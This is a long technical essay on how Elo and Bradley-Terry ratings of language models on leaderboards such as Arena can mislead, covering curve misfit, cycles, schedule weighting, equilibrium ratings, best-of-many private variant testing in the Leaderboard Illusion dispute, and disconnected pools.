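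Neither result shows how the curve performs in lopsided pairs, where it could be badly wrong without moving the average much. The same study also proves that a long record will put the models in the right order even with the wrong curve, provided that stronger models do at least as well as weaker ones against every opponent and all pairs are equally likely to meet. If some pairs are more likely to meet than others, the right order is no longer guaranteed.

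Evaluations that use language models as judges have a more visible problem. Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, had eight such judges compare answers from 55 Arena models, then compared the resulting ratings with those from human votes. The rankings agreed well, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.98, but the ratings were off by an average of 27.5 to 63.4 points, depending on the judge. Every judge tended to overrate strong models and underrate weak ones. As in chess, this made the ratings too spread out, so favourites won fewer human votes than the ratings predicted.

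Kargi and Salinas trace most of the error to how evaluators record the judge's verdict. Scores of 9 and 8 show a much weaker preference than scores of 8 and 2, but evaluators usually record both as a plain win. Converting the score differences into probabilities and fitting those instead cut the average error to 17.9 points.

Random votes flatten the curve, while a judge that consistently picks up small differences steepens it. *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) found that judges differ most when the two models are far apart, because strong judges consistently pick the better answer in those pairs and weak judges still don't. The right curve for lopsided pairs therefore depends on the judge, so a correction worked out for one judge may not suit another.

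### Which fixes carry over from chess

Sonas's comparison of actual and expected scores by rating gap would be easy to repeat for language models. An evaluator can fit the ratings on some of the votes, group the remaining votes by rating gap, and check whether favourites score as the curve predicts. The groups should also separate highly rated favourites from lower-rated ones, since errors in opposite directions can cancel out, as they nearly did for some chess players in 2010. None of the studies above reports this check for human votes on language models, though Arena has more than enough votes for it.

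The check is unreliable on small benchmarks. When each model has played only a few matches, those at the top are partly there by luck, so they will fall short of their expected scores even if the curve is right. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) uses a related test, which flags a possible misfit when each pair's past win rate predicts new comparisons better than the Bradley-Terry model does. That test is also unreliable in small samples, because a pair's past win rate is then a poor predictor and even a badly fitting model can beat it.

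If the check finds a misfit, the evaluator can estimate the shape of the curve along with the strengths. Changing the curve's overall steepness doesn't change the predictions of a Bradley-Terry fit, because the strengths rescale to compensate. A ceiling below 100% on the predicted win rate is more useful, and unlike FIDE's ceiling, it would be estimated from the results. *am-ELO* (2025) instead gives each annotator a separate slope. An annotator who votes at random gets a slope near zero and has little influence on the ratings, while one who tends to prefer the weaker model gets a negative slope. This works only if each annotator has cast enough votes to estimate a slope.

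Evaluators can also limit large mismatches. Since December 2024, FIDE's rules for rapid and blitz chess have left a game unrated if the players' ratings differ by 600 points or more and either is rated above 2600. The rule discards results, but it doesn't favour wins over losses, because the rating gap is known before play begins. Enforcing such a rule late can cause disputes. FIDE failed to apply its rule until September 2025, and when it then took points back, the grandmaster Oleksandr Bortnyk accused it of stealing them.

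Mismatches also waste evaluations. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks that compare every model with one fixed opponent. They tried 22 opponents on the same 750 prompts and compared each ranking with one based on all possible pairs. The strongest opponent, OpenAI's o3, gave the least accurate ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.82, against 0.96 for the mid-level Gemma 3 27B. On about 500 of the prompts, o3 beat every other model, so those prompts did not help rank the other models. The ranking was less reliable even though no model had an easier schedule than another.

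For a small benchmark, avoiding extreme mismatches is the most practical of these fixes, since it needs no extra data and makes the shape of the curve matter less. Strong and weak models should still have some opponents in common. A platform with millions of votes can keep its lopsided pairs and use them to fit the curve. FIDE's 2650 threshold is the one part of the chess solution that evaluators shouldn't copy, because it gives the same result a different value depending on whether the competitor is above or below the threshold.

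## When no single order of strength exists

Even with the right curve, ratings can mislead if the competitors have no single order of strength. *Intransitivity* is a cycle in which A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A. Suppose the favourite in each pair wins 70% of the time, which corresponds to a 147-point Elo lead. A should then be 147 points above B, B 147 above C, and C 147 above A, but no three ratings can satisfy all three gaps.

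If the three pairs meet equally often, each model wins half its games and a Bradley-Terry fit rates them equally. If A instead meets B eight times as often as either meets C, then out of 1,000 games, 800 are between A and B, and each of them plays C 100 times. A wins 560 games against B and 30 against C, or 590 out of 900. B wins 240 games against A and 70 against C, or 310 out of 900. The fit now puts A about 59 points above C and B about 59 points below C, so it predicts that A will beat C 58% of the time. The true figure is 30%.

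A million more games in the same proportions would not change these ratings, but would shrink their margins of error almost to zero. The organiser could put any of the three models first by changing which pair meets most often. B would lead if B and C did, and C would lead if C and A did. An uneven schedule is harmless when a single strength per competitor can account for the results. Here, each rating combines inconsistent results, and the schedule determines how much each match-up counts.

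### Specialists and cycles

Games with several workable strategies often produce this kind of conflict. In StarCraft II, a video game, players choose which combat units to build, and a choice that works against one opponent can fail against another. Lee and Chen (2025), in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity*, fitted a model that allows for this to professional matches. They estimated that more than 70% of trios of players broke a strict consistency rule, under which everybody should do at least as well against the weaker of two players as against the stronger. A trio can break this rule without forming a cycle. If the odds of every match-up were random, the share breaking it would be only slightly higher, at 75%.

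A language model in a blind vote has no information about its opponent and can't adapt to it, but pooled votes can still form a cycle because models are better at some prompts than others. Suppose coding, essay and maths prompts are equally common. From best to worst, the order is always A, B, C on coding; B, C, A on essays; and C, A, B on maths. A then beats B on coding and maths, B beats C on coding and essays, and C beats A on essays and maths. The winner in each pairing gets two thirds of the pooled votes, even though the order is consistent within each type of prompt. Voters with different tastes can produce the same pattern.

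A single rating can put two models in the wrong order even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats both B and C 55% of the time, while B beats C 73% of the time. If every pair counts equally, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks models by their average win rate, so it puts B, which averages 59%, about 19 points above A, which averages 55%. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) gives a similar example and attributes it to voters' limited attention. A's advantages might be large but hard to notice, while B's advantage over C is obvious.

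### Cycles, noise and failures of method

A cycle in a table of win rates is, by itself, weak evidence that the models have no single order of strength. If three models are equally good, chance decides which model in each pair gets the majority, and the three majorities form a cycle about a quarter of the time, however many people vote. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in early Arena data GPT-4 beat every other selected model more than half the time, but the win rates didn't fit a complete order. Those are raw win rates, so noise may explain some of the conflicts.

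Xing tested whether noise was enough to explain these cycles. In the Bradley-Terry model, the rating gaps around any loop of models must add up to zero, whereas in the 70% example they add up to 441 points. In 15,001 Arena votes on 74 pairs of models, Xing found that even the best-fitting ratings left 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds (the logarithm of wins divided by losses) unexplained. In simulated votes that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, the unexplained share averaged 2.5%, and it reached 4.2% in less than 1% of the simulations.

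The departure from a single scale is therefore real but small. After allowing for noise, Xing estimates that using a single scale loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote. A forecaster who misjudged every pair's win rate by 2 percentage points would lose about as much. For an evenly matched pair, that error equals about 15 Elo points, enough to matter between close rivals, though errors against different opponents partly cancel in a model's overall rating. The loss was largest on coding prompts. Xing concedes that pooling votes from different people and prompts can create cycles, so the result doesn't show that limited attention is the cause.

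Ranking methods can also contradict majority results that are consistent with each other. *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) examined trios in which model i beat j in most of their comparisons and j beat k in most of theirs. A Bradley-Terry fit preserved the order i, j, k for 77% of the trios in about 245,000 Arena votes, and for 57% in SLAM, a controlled dataset of 2,858 comparisons among 11 models. Elo preserved it for 68% and 53%. A standard test found no significant inconsistency in either dataset, so true cycles can't explain most of the failures.

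These percentages make the methods look worse than they are. SLAM has about 52 comparisons per pair, which gives each win rate a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Many of its majorities are therefore partly luck, and a fit that reverses one of them based on the other results may be closer to the truth. Kendall's test, which Daynauth and colleagues used, also uses only the winner of each pair. Xing's test uses the size of each win as well, so it can detect a misfit even when there are no cycles.

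### Close relatives

Much of the measurable misfit on Arena follows a pattern unrelated to cycles, in which votes between closely related models are more one-sided than the ratings imply. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 1.8 million votes on 129 models. Compared with unrelated pairs, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large between versions of one model, 1.26 times between different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 times between other models from the same lab. For example, Llama 3 70B beat Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against the same other opponents implied 60.3%. The true lead was 105 Elo points, compared with an implied 73.

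The usual explanation comes from research on human choice. Two near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so a voter compares them on the few details that differ, and the better one wins fairly consistently. The choice between unrelated models depends more on taste. Bakshi and colleagues found that the effect persisted when they changed how they treated ties, prompts and release dates. It also appeared in a newer, much smaller set of votes, although the estimates for each type of relative in that set were too uncertain to rely on individually.

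The choice of opponents therefore matters to a lab that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one. Ratings built from games against other labs' models will understate the improvement, and adding more of those games won't fix this. In simulations by Bakshi and colleagues, about 260 direct votes were enough to measure the win rate between two related models to within 3 percentage points. Using votes against other opponents left an error of about 2.5 points, no matter how many votes there were.

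The effect on the leaderboard as a whole was small. About 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, and correcting for relatives moved the average model by 2.2 points and no model by more than 8. Bakshi and colleagues also tried statistical models that can represent cycles of any kind. These cut the error on held-out votes by no more than about 0.02%, and did worse than a plain Bradley-Terry fit on held-out pairs of AI models. If Arena has stable cycles, they are too weak or too rare to help predict votes.

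### Language models as judges

Automated judges' verdicts are more visibly inconsistent. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two OpenAI models to judge answers to the prompts in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares every model with one fixed opponent. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts formed a cycle on 4% of prompts when the three competing models were far apart in quality, and on 8% when they were close. Verdicts from the older GPT-3.5-Turbo formed a cycle on 21% to 23% of prompts regardless of the quality gaps, close to the 25% expected from random guessing.

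Most of these contradictions disappeared when the results were averaged across all the prompts. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the win rates among 20 models contained no cycles, as long as it judged each pair of answers in both orders. The ranking still changed with the fixed opponent, because the size of a model's wins was not consistent across opponents. When Xu and colleagues played every model against every other and fitted Bradley-Terry ratings, the rank correlation with Arena rose modestly, from 0.950 to 0.964, but the method needed 190 pairings instead of 19.

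Newer judges are not necessarily more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers, reports cycles in 4.7% of trios for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates leave out trios whose first two verdicts already rule out a cycle, which tends to raise them. They therefore aren't directly comparable with the rates for GPT-4-Turbo.

### Inverse probability weighting

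In the opening example, the ratings depended on the schedule because 80% of the games were between A and B. *Inverse probability weighting* removes this dependence by weighting each game by one divided by the chance of drawing that pair. Each game between A and B then counts 1/0.8 = 1.25 times, and each game against C counts 1/0.1 = 10 times. The 800 games between A and B have a total weight of 1,000, as do the 100 games between A and C and the 100 between B and C. A Bradley-Terry fit to the weighted games rates the three models equally, as it would if each pair had played equally often.

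Chiang and colleagues wrote this correction into Arena's method in 2024. Their fit chooses the ratings that minimise

sum over all votes of [1 / P(pair)] × loss(h, p)

where P(pair) is the chance of drawing the pair, h is 1 if the first model wins and 0 if it loses, and p is the predicted chance that it wins. The loss is

loss(h, p) = −[h ln p + (1 − h) ln(1 − p)]

which is small when the prediction gave the actual result a high probability. Without the factor 1/P(pair), this is an ordinary Bradley-Terry fit.

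Even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, the weighted fit, with enough votes, ranks models by their average win rate against an opponent drawn at random from the rest of the list. Chiang and colleagues calculate the margins of error with a "sandwich" formula, which uses how far the results fell from the Bradley-Terry predictions to estimate uncertainty. The margins therefore remain valid in large samples even when Bradley-Terry doesn't fit.

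The correction makes the ratings less precise. In the example, the 200 games against C carry two thirds of the total weight, so a lucky streak in those games moves the ratings a lot. The 1,000 weighted games are about as informative as 424 games spread evenly over the three pairs. The platform also has to know its chance of selecting each pair, and every pair needs some chance of meeting. Sargent and colleagues prove that if a pair's chance of selection shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved method can estimate its win rate at the usual speed, where quadrupling the votes halves the error.

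Sargent and colleagues also tested how much the weighting matters. Their simulation used answers from 10 language models to about 64,000 prompts, with a reward model (a program that scores answers) in place of the voters. Each run had 10,000 votes and drew pairs by one of four rules, except for a tenth of the draws, which were random. They then calculated 90% confidence intervals for the gaps between all 45 pairs of models. The table gives the share of runs in which the interval contained the true gap, for the pair with the lowest share. PP-Rank, their own method, adds an AI judge's predictions to the weighted fit and uses the human votes to correct the judge's errors.

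| Rule for drawing pairs | Unweighted fit | Weighted fit | PP-Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly among the current top five | 40% | 88% | 88% |
| Favours models with close ratings | 50% | 87% | 88% |
| Arena's 2024 rule | 88% | 88% | 87% |
| Variant of Arena's 2025 rule | 72% | 88% | 88% |

Every row used the same simulated preferences, so the failures in the second column come from how the pairs were drawn. Arena's 2024 rule did no harm because it spread the votes almost evenly. The 40% figure is for 10,000 votes and would get worse with more votes, because the intervals would narrow around the wrong value. The figure may not carry over to human voters, whose preferences could fit the Bradley-Terry model better or worse than a reward model's.

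Weighting removes the bias but leaves a lot of random error. When most votes went to the top five models, the weighted fit had a mean squared error of 0.0112, or a typical error of about 18 Elo points per model, and it ranked all 10 models correctly in only 29% of runs. PP-Rank reduced the mean squared error to 0.0072, or a typical error of about 15 Elo points, and ranked all 10 correctly in 36% of runs.

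### The weighting in Arena's current software

Arena has reweighted the battles behind its leaderboards since July 2025, but it describes the method differently from the 2024 paper. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), battles are weighted "inversely proportionally to how frequently they appear". Arena's stated aim is to treat all models fairly when new or retired ones have fewer votes. The company, then called LMArena, gave the same reason when it released Arena-Rank, the open-source package that calculates the rankings. Arena warns in the changelog that the weights widen the margins of error and so produce more ties.

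The 2024 formula uses the probability of drawing a pair, while the changelog refers to how often battles have occurred. If the software counts battles separately for each pair, the two corrections are nearly the same, because over many votes a pair's share of the battles approaches its average chance of being drawn. Every pair that has battled would then count equally.

If the software counts battles for each model, the correction is different and incomplete. In the opening example, A and B each appear in 90% of the games and C in 20%. Dividing each game's weight by the product of its two models' shares would still leave A about 24 points above C. Neither description states which count the software uses. The phrase "how frequently they appear" refers to battles, which suggests pairs, but the surrounding explanation is all about models.

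When a platform chooses models based on the prompt, as in the earlier example of the coding specialist, even a count for each pair can't correct the bias. Sargent and colleagues let the probability of drawing a pair depend on the prompt, so their weighting can restore the right balance of prompts, provided that the pair has some chance of being drawn for every kind of prompt.

### Copies and equilibrium ratings

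Equal weighting stops the schedule from affecting the target, but the ratings still depend on which models are on the list. If an exact copy of A joins the three models in the cycle and every pair meets equally often, C has two opponents that it usually beats, and B has two that usually beat it. The fit then puts C about 35 points above A, and B about 35 points below A, although none of the models has changed. Leaderboards contain many near-identical entries. In July 2026, for example, Arena added Claude Opus 5 to its text leaderboard as two entries with different settings, "high" and "max".

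In *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, a rating that ignores such copies. It treats the table of results as a game in which two players each secretly pick a competitor, and the player whose pick does better wins. The method finds a mix of picks that no single competitor can beat on average, known as a Nash equilibrium. If several mixes qualify, it takes the most evenly spread one. Each competitor's rating is its average result against that mix.

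In the three-model cycle, the equilibrium gives each model a third of the weight, and all three have the same rating. If evaluators add a copy of A, A and its copy share A's third, so no rating changes. Balduzzi and colleagues argue that evaluators can therefore include as many competitors and tasks as they can run, without worrying that weak or redundant ones will bias the results.

Nash averaging has a drawback when one competitor beats all the others, even narrowly. The equilibrium then puts all its weight on that competitor, and every other rating depends only on results against it. GPT-4 beat every other model in the early Arena data, so Nash averaging would have discarded every vote that didn't involve GPT-4. Comparing every model with the strongest one was also the least accurate choice in the study of fixed opponents by Don-Yehiya and colleagues. The weights can also be unstable.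 If two closely matched models both beat all the rest, a few votes between them could shift all the weight from one to the other and reorder the models below.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) acknowledges some of these limits. The weights depend on which competitors the evaluator supplies, the method works best when those competitors are varied, and users lose control over what counts. In *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), Lanctot and colleagues expand on the last point, objecting that Nash averaging may judge AI agents on just a few tasks when results for many more are available. Because the method ignores copies of a task, an evaluator also can't give an important task more weight by repeating it. They note that adding copies does change multidimensional Elo, a rating from the 2018 paper that can represent cycles.

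*Deviation Ratings* (Marris et al., 2025) extends the idea to games with any number of players. It uses a broader kind of equilibrium, in which players receive suggested picks from a shared random plan and none can expect to gain by committing to one fixed pick instead. A competitor's rating is what a player would expect to gain by switching to it, so no rating can be above zero. The ratings always exist, are unique, and don't change when someone adds a copy of a competitor or an entry that picks at random among existing competitors.

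Deviation ratings generalise Nash averaging, and in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the two methods' ratings differ only by a constant. A table of head-to-head votes is a game of this kind, so deviation ratings have the same trouble with a dominant model as Nash averaging. Marris and colleagues also point out that there is no general measure for comparing rating methods. The case for their method therefore depends on its mathematical properties, and evaluators have to decide whether they want those properties.

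### Choosing the weights

Giving every pair of models equal weight is also a choice about what to estimate, and developers can shift that target by submitting more versions of a model. The main advantage of equal weighting over an unweighted fit is that the target doesn't change when the platform changes how it draws pairs.

Nothing in the method requires the weights to be equal, however. An evaluator can replace 1/P(pair) with

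(desired share of that pair) / P(pair)

and aim for any mix of opponents that has enough data. A company that is choosing among five current models could give all the weight to the 10 pairs they form, and a leaderboard could divide one entry's weight among several settings of the same model. Lee and Chen take a similar approach for competitors with no overall order, scoring each by its average strength within whatever group the evaluator selects. Nash averaging takes this decision away from the evaluator, but the equilibrium mix is still a mix of opponents, and there is little reason to expect it to match what users need.

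For votes on chatbots, explicit weights are the better of the two fixes. The evidence from Arena points to small departures from a single order and no strong cycles, so an equilibrium method would correct too little to justify the data it tends to discard. A more direct alternative is to publish the win rate of every pair, which Chiang and colleagues also estimate and which doesn't assume any order. But Arena's November leaderboard averages only about 100 votes per possible pair, so a typical win rate would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

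## Unreported results and the best of many submissions

Correcting for the schedule can't help when someone chooses which results to report after seeing them. For example, a red team may report only its successful attacks, or a lab may test many versions of a model and publish only the best score.

In chess, Nakamura chose weak opponents, but FIDE would have rated any losses as well as his wins. Suppose instead that a correctly rated player could play ten private events, each with ten games against equal opponents, and have only the best event rated. If no games were drawn, the player would win about 7.4 games in the best event on average, while the rating predicts 5. With a K-factor of 10, the player would gain about 24 points without improving.

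The NCAA's newer index also drops some results after the games are played, but every team knows the rule and benefits from it in the same way. Privately choosing which results to report helps only those who get to choose, and outsiders can't tell how much it helped.

### How much luck the best score contains

On Arena, the size of the error depends on how noisy the scores are. A vote between two equally strong models is like a coin toss, so after 3,000 votes a model's win rate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.5/√3000, or 0.9 percentage points. Near even odds, one percentage point equals about 7 Elo points, so the rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points and a 95% margin of error of about twice that.

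Now suppose a lab submits N variants that are exactly equal in strength and keeps the one with the highest score. If F(x) is the chance that one variant's error is below x, the chance that all N errors are below x is

F(x)^N

This chance falls as N grows, so the largest error tends to rise. With normally distributed errors, the higher of two identical variants' scores is 0.56 standard errors too high on average, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 too high. The table converts these figures into Elo points. Its last two columns assume that the winning variant keeps its 3,000 old votes and collects new ones.

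| Identical variants tested | Standard errors too high | Points too high at 3,000 votes | After 2,000 more votes | After 27,000 more votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3.6 | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 9.8 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 12.7 | 7.6 | 1.3 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 14.3 | 8.6 | 1.4 |

Most of the error comes from the first few variants. Going from 1 to 10 variants adds almost 10 points to the error, while going from 10 to 50 adds less than 5. As new votes come in, the lucky ones still count, so the error shrinks in proportion to the old votes' share of the total.

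### The Leaderboard Illusion

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), by Singh, Nan and colleagues, examined how much labs were doing this on Arena. It used about 2 million battles and covered 243 models from 42 providers. Some of the researchers had a stake in the outcome because they had submitted models for Cohere, an AI company. They began the study after noticing that one of those models seemed to appear in few battles. When they asked Arena about it in November 2024, they learned that some labs were privately testing several variants.

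Arena left private battles out of the data it released, so Singh and colleagues had to find the private variants on the site. Between January and March 2025 they collected 5,864 battles, about 150 a day, and asked the models who they were. Arena's filter discards votes from such battles, and as a further precaution the researchers voted only for ties. On the main leaderboard they found 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for images. Meta later made one model public, and it took second place.

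A model's answer about who made it is not always reliable. One of Arena's experimental systems, which passes prompts on to other companies' models, answered that it was ChatGPT. The study identified two of the 27 Meta variants from a single answer each, although their names belong to a numbered series whose other members gave similar answers. The count could be slightly off, but Arena, which disputed many of the study's other claims, did not dispute it.

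Singh and colleagues also cite circumstantial evidence that the practice was older. Google took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI took it on 20 November, and Google regained it a day later with another model. The researchers argue that no lab could develop two leading models in a week unless it was testing them in parallel. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many variants either lab tried.

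One of the study's two estimates of the benefit of private testing comes from a simulation. Singh and colleagues gave model variants true scores that varied around 1200 and recorded the best score as they added variants. In the second version of the paper, the main text and an appendix give a gain of about 50 points for 20 variants, but a summary gives about 100 points for 10. The same simulation can't produce both results, because the expected gain rises with the number of variants. The researchers' slides for NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, repeat the finding without giving the size of the gain.

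The gain in such a simulation depends almost entirely on how much the variants' scores are assumed to differ. A gain of 50 points from 20 variants requires a standard deviation of about 27 points, and a gain of 100 points from 10 variants requires about 65. Singh and colleagues couldn't check either assumption because they had no access to the scores of other labs' private variants.

They therefore ran live tests in March 2025 with Cohere's own models. They submitted the same version of Aya Vision 8B twice, without telling Arena. The two copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B scored 1097 and 1059, with margins of about 27 and 21 points, and nine models ranked between them.

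The 17-point gap between the identical copies is unsurprising, since chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in four if the margins are the usual 95% ones. Publishing the higher score would still have given Cohere about 8 points more than the average of the two. The 38-point gap between the different versions has a margin of about 34, so it is probably real, but the true difference could be anywhere from a few points to about 70.

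### Arena's reply

Arena first responded that it publishes only the score of the model a lab releases, so labs can't report the highest score they got in testing. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, objected that this misses the main complaint, which is that a lab can still test dozens of variants, release the one with the highest score and withdraw the rest without disclosing their scores.

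In a longer reply, Arena argued that the boost from private testing is minimal. In its own simulation, the gain was around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and Arena expects even that to fade to zero as new users vote. It called the study's simulation unrelated to the platform because Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread of the scores arbitrarily. For the identical copies, it gave the lower score as 1054 and said the difference was within the expected noise because the confidence intervals overlapped.

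Arena also rejected the charge of favouritism in its reply. It said that it had published its policy on unreleased models in March 2024, and that any lab could submit as many variants as the platform had room for. Large labs submitted more variants, it said, because they developed more models. Cohere itself had tested nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI. Arena also corrected the study's count of open models, which had left out models such as Llama.

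The evidence on whether developers had equal access to private testing is mixed. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic labs and inferred that only some developers knew they could test several, but academic labs may have had fewer variants to test. However, Arena promised in the same reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that every provider could test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear. Cohere's tests are weak evidence of equal access, because its staff had learned of the practice by asking, and they submitted at least four of the variants as experiments for the study.

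Arena's 11 points are close to the 14 in the table. Ties could account for the difference, since a tie adds less noise than a win or a loss. If two fifths of the votes were ties, the standard error would fall from 6.3 points to 4.9, and the best of 50 would be about 11 points too high. Singh and colleagues' appendix gives 17.7 points for 50 identical variants, but it uses the formula

standard error × √(2 ln N)

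which is an upper limit on the expected error. The two sides therefore roughly agree about luck. Arena's description of the effect as minimal is harder to accept, because 11 points is more than the seven-point gap between the top two models on the November 2026 leaderboard.

### Lucky scores and better variants

Most of the remaining disagreement is about variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical note on the simulation, objects that the study confuses random error with the selection of a better model. Random error shrinks with more votes, and the note describes helping a lab find its best model as "part of a benchmark's job".

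An example in the appendix to *The Leaderboard Illusion* can separate the two effects. Suppose a lab's 50 variants have true strengths with a standard deviation of 20 points, and each gets 3,000 votes. The scores will have a variance of about 440, of which 400 comes from true differences and 40 from noise. The highest score will be about 47 points above the variants' average. About 91% of that lead will be real on average, so the winning variant is about 43 points stronger than the average variant and its score is about 4 points too high.

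When the variants were identical, the whole 14-point lead was luck. When variants differ more, the winner's lead grows, but luck accounts for a smaller share of it. Singh and colleagues treat the entire lead as bias and warn that it doesn't vanish with more votes. If voters compared the models again, they would confirm the part that remains after more votes.

The same arithmetic applies to another of the study's simulations, in which a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one. Suppose lab A's variants average 20 points below lab B's, and both families vary as much as in the last example. Lab B submits one variant chosen at random, while lab A publishes the best of ten. On average, lab A's score will be about 12 points higher, and the actual strength of its released model will be about 9 points higher. This ranking is correct for the two released models but wrong for the labs' typical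 models. Lab B might have ranked first if it had known that it could also publish the best of ten.

The 43 points in the earlier example belong in the score if it is meant to measure how often Arena's voters prefer the released model. If it is meant to measure how useful the model is in general, some of those points may overstate the model's skill, because a variant can win votes through its length, formatting or tone. Suppose half of the variance in the variants' true Arena strength comes from style that has no value elsewhere. On average, about 21 of the 43 points will then reflect style, and new votes won't remove them, because the new voters will have the same tastes.

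Meta's Llama 4 shows that labs do cater to those tastes. In 2025, Meta put a different version on the leaderboard from the one it released to the public. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". More votes would have made the customised model's score more precise, but users could still have learned little from it about the model they could download.

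Private testing can also help a lab train for the leaderboard, because it gives the lab more of the voters' prompts. Cohere received more than three times as many prompts when it tested three variants instead of one. Singh and colleagues found that adding Arena data to a model's training improved its results on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, by up to a relative 112%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses an AI judge, so the figure doesn't measure a gain on the live leaderboard. That objection is fair, but the difference between ArenaHard and other tasks is still consistent with some of the gain being specific to this kind of test.

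### Arena's current policy

Arena still lets labs test multiple variants privately. The October 2026 version of its policy sets no fixed limit beyond what its systems can handle. An unreleased model appears under an anonymous label until the lab withdraws it or it has enough votes for a stable rating, which takes at least 1,000. Arena then gives the lab the results privately and removes the model. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated 30 April, set out the same terms.

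Labs have less freedom once a model is public. They can't stop a test that has begun, and Arena publishes the score when the test is complete. A lab that wants a score on the leaderboard shortly before the public release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can evaluate it again. These rules address the problem in the Llama 4 case, but they don't stop labs from choosing among private variants.

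In its 2025 reply, Arena promised that if a lab had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the model's score as "provisional" until the model had 2,000 fresh votes. That September, Arena introduced a broader but vaguer rule, which labels any released model that was first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until it has "enough" fresh votes.

The label marks a score as subject to change but doesn't correct the score. The policy doesn't mention dropping votes cast before the release. If Arena keeps them, adding 2,000 new votes to 3,000 old ones would remove only 40% of the inflation due to luck, and the best of 50 identical variants would still score almost 9 points too high when the label was removed.

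### Comparing the fixes

Scoring a model only on votes cast after the lab has chosen it removes the bias from picking the luckiest variant, whether the lab tested two variants or 200. The new votes had no influence on the choice, so their errors are as likely to be negative as positive. This works only if the lab can't withdraw the model after seeing the new results, which Arena's rule against stopping public tests already ensures.

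The drawback is lower precision. With 2,000 fresh votes the standard error is 7.8 points, compared with 4.9 for all 5,000 votes. But the extra error doesn't favour labs that test more variants, and it shrinks as more votes come in. The change would be technically simple. In July 2026 Arena recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from 1 July onwards, though it gave no reason.

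Singh and colleagues recommend a strict limit on the number of variants per provider. This would make access more equal but would do little to reduce the effect of luck, because even the best of ten identical variants scores almost 10 points too high at 3,000 votes. It would also make Arena less useful for finding good models. In the example with a true spread of 20 points, the best of ten variants is about 29 points stronger than average, compared with 43 for the best of 50. A lab with many variants could still narrow them down with its own tests before submitting.

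They also want Arena to publish the scores of all tested variants permanently. An analyst could then compare the spread of a lab's scores with their standard errors. If 50 scores vary by only about 6 points, the differences are probably noise, and the family's average is a better estimate of the winner's strength than the winner's own score. If they vary by about 21 points, about nine tenths of the winner's lead is probably real. But labs would have to reveal how their unreleased models performed, which might lead them to test elsewhere.

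Willison asked for a footnote giving the number of variants and their scores. Publishing only the number would reveal less about unreleased models and still let readers estimate how much of the winning score might be due to luck. Arena has moved only part of the way towards such disclosure. In the mid-2025 version of its *Chatbot Arena Policy*, LMArena promised to release every vote used for the public leaderboard, but to label data on unlisted models "anonymous". Outsiders could then see that such models existed, but not which lab had made them. In the current policy, it promises to release only a fraction of the data.

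Fresh votes are the best of these fixes for luck, and Arena could adopt them without asking labs to disclose anything. They don't show whether a lab chose its model for qualities that matter only to Arena's voters. To find that out, an evaluator would have to test the released model on other tasks, preferably against the variants the lab rejected.

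## Isolated pools and retired models

Even a complete and accurate record can't rank two models if no chain of games connects them. Suppose models A, B and C have played only one another, and so have X, Y and Z. If the first model in each group leads the second by 100 points and the second leads the third by 100, an analyst could rate both groups at 1600, 1500 and 1400. But adding 1,000 points to the ratings of X, Y and Z would predict every recorded game equally well, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the differences between opponents' ratings. The gap between the groups is therefore arbitrary, and more games within each group wouldn't change that. For the same reason, a score of 1500 on one leaderboard can't be compared with a 1500 on another if the two have no models in common.

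Now suppose B and Y play four games and B wins three. These games are the only link, so the fit has to match them exactly, and it puts B 191 points above Y. The 95% margin of error is roughly 390 points either way, so Y could easily be the stronger model. With 100 games and the same win rate, the margin would be about 79 points. A margin of 20 points would take about 1,160 games, even if B and Y were closely matched.

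### Ford's condition

In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford worked out exactly when a Bradley-Terry fit has a single, finite answer. Fang and colleagues explain that this depends on the results as well as the pairings. For every way of splitting the models into two groups, at least one model in each group must have beaten a model in the other. Games between the groups aren't enough if one group won them all. On Arena, a single tie between the groups meets the requirement for that split, because it counts as half a win for each side.

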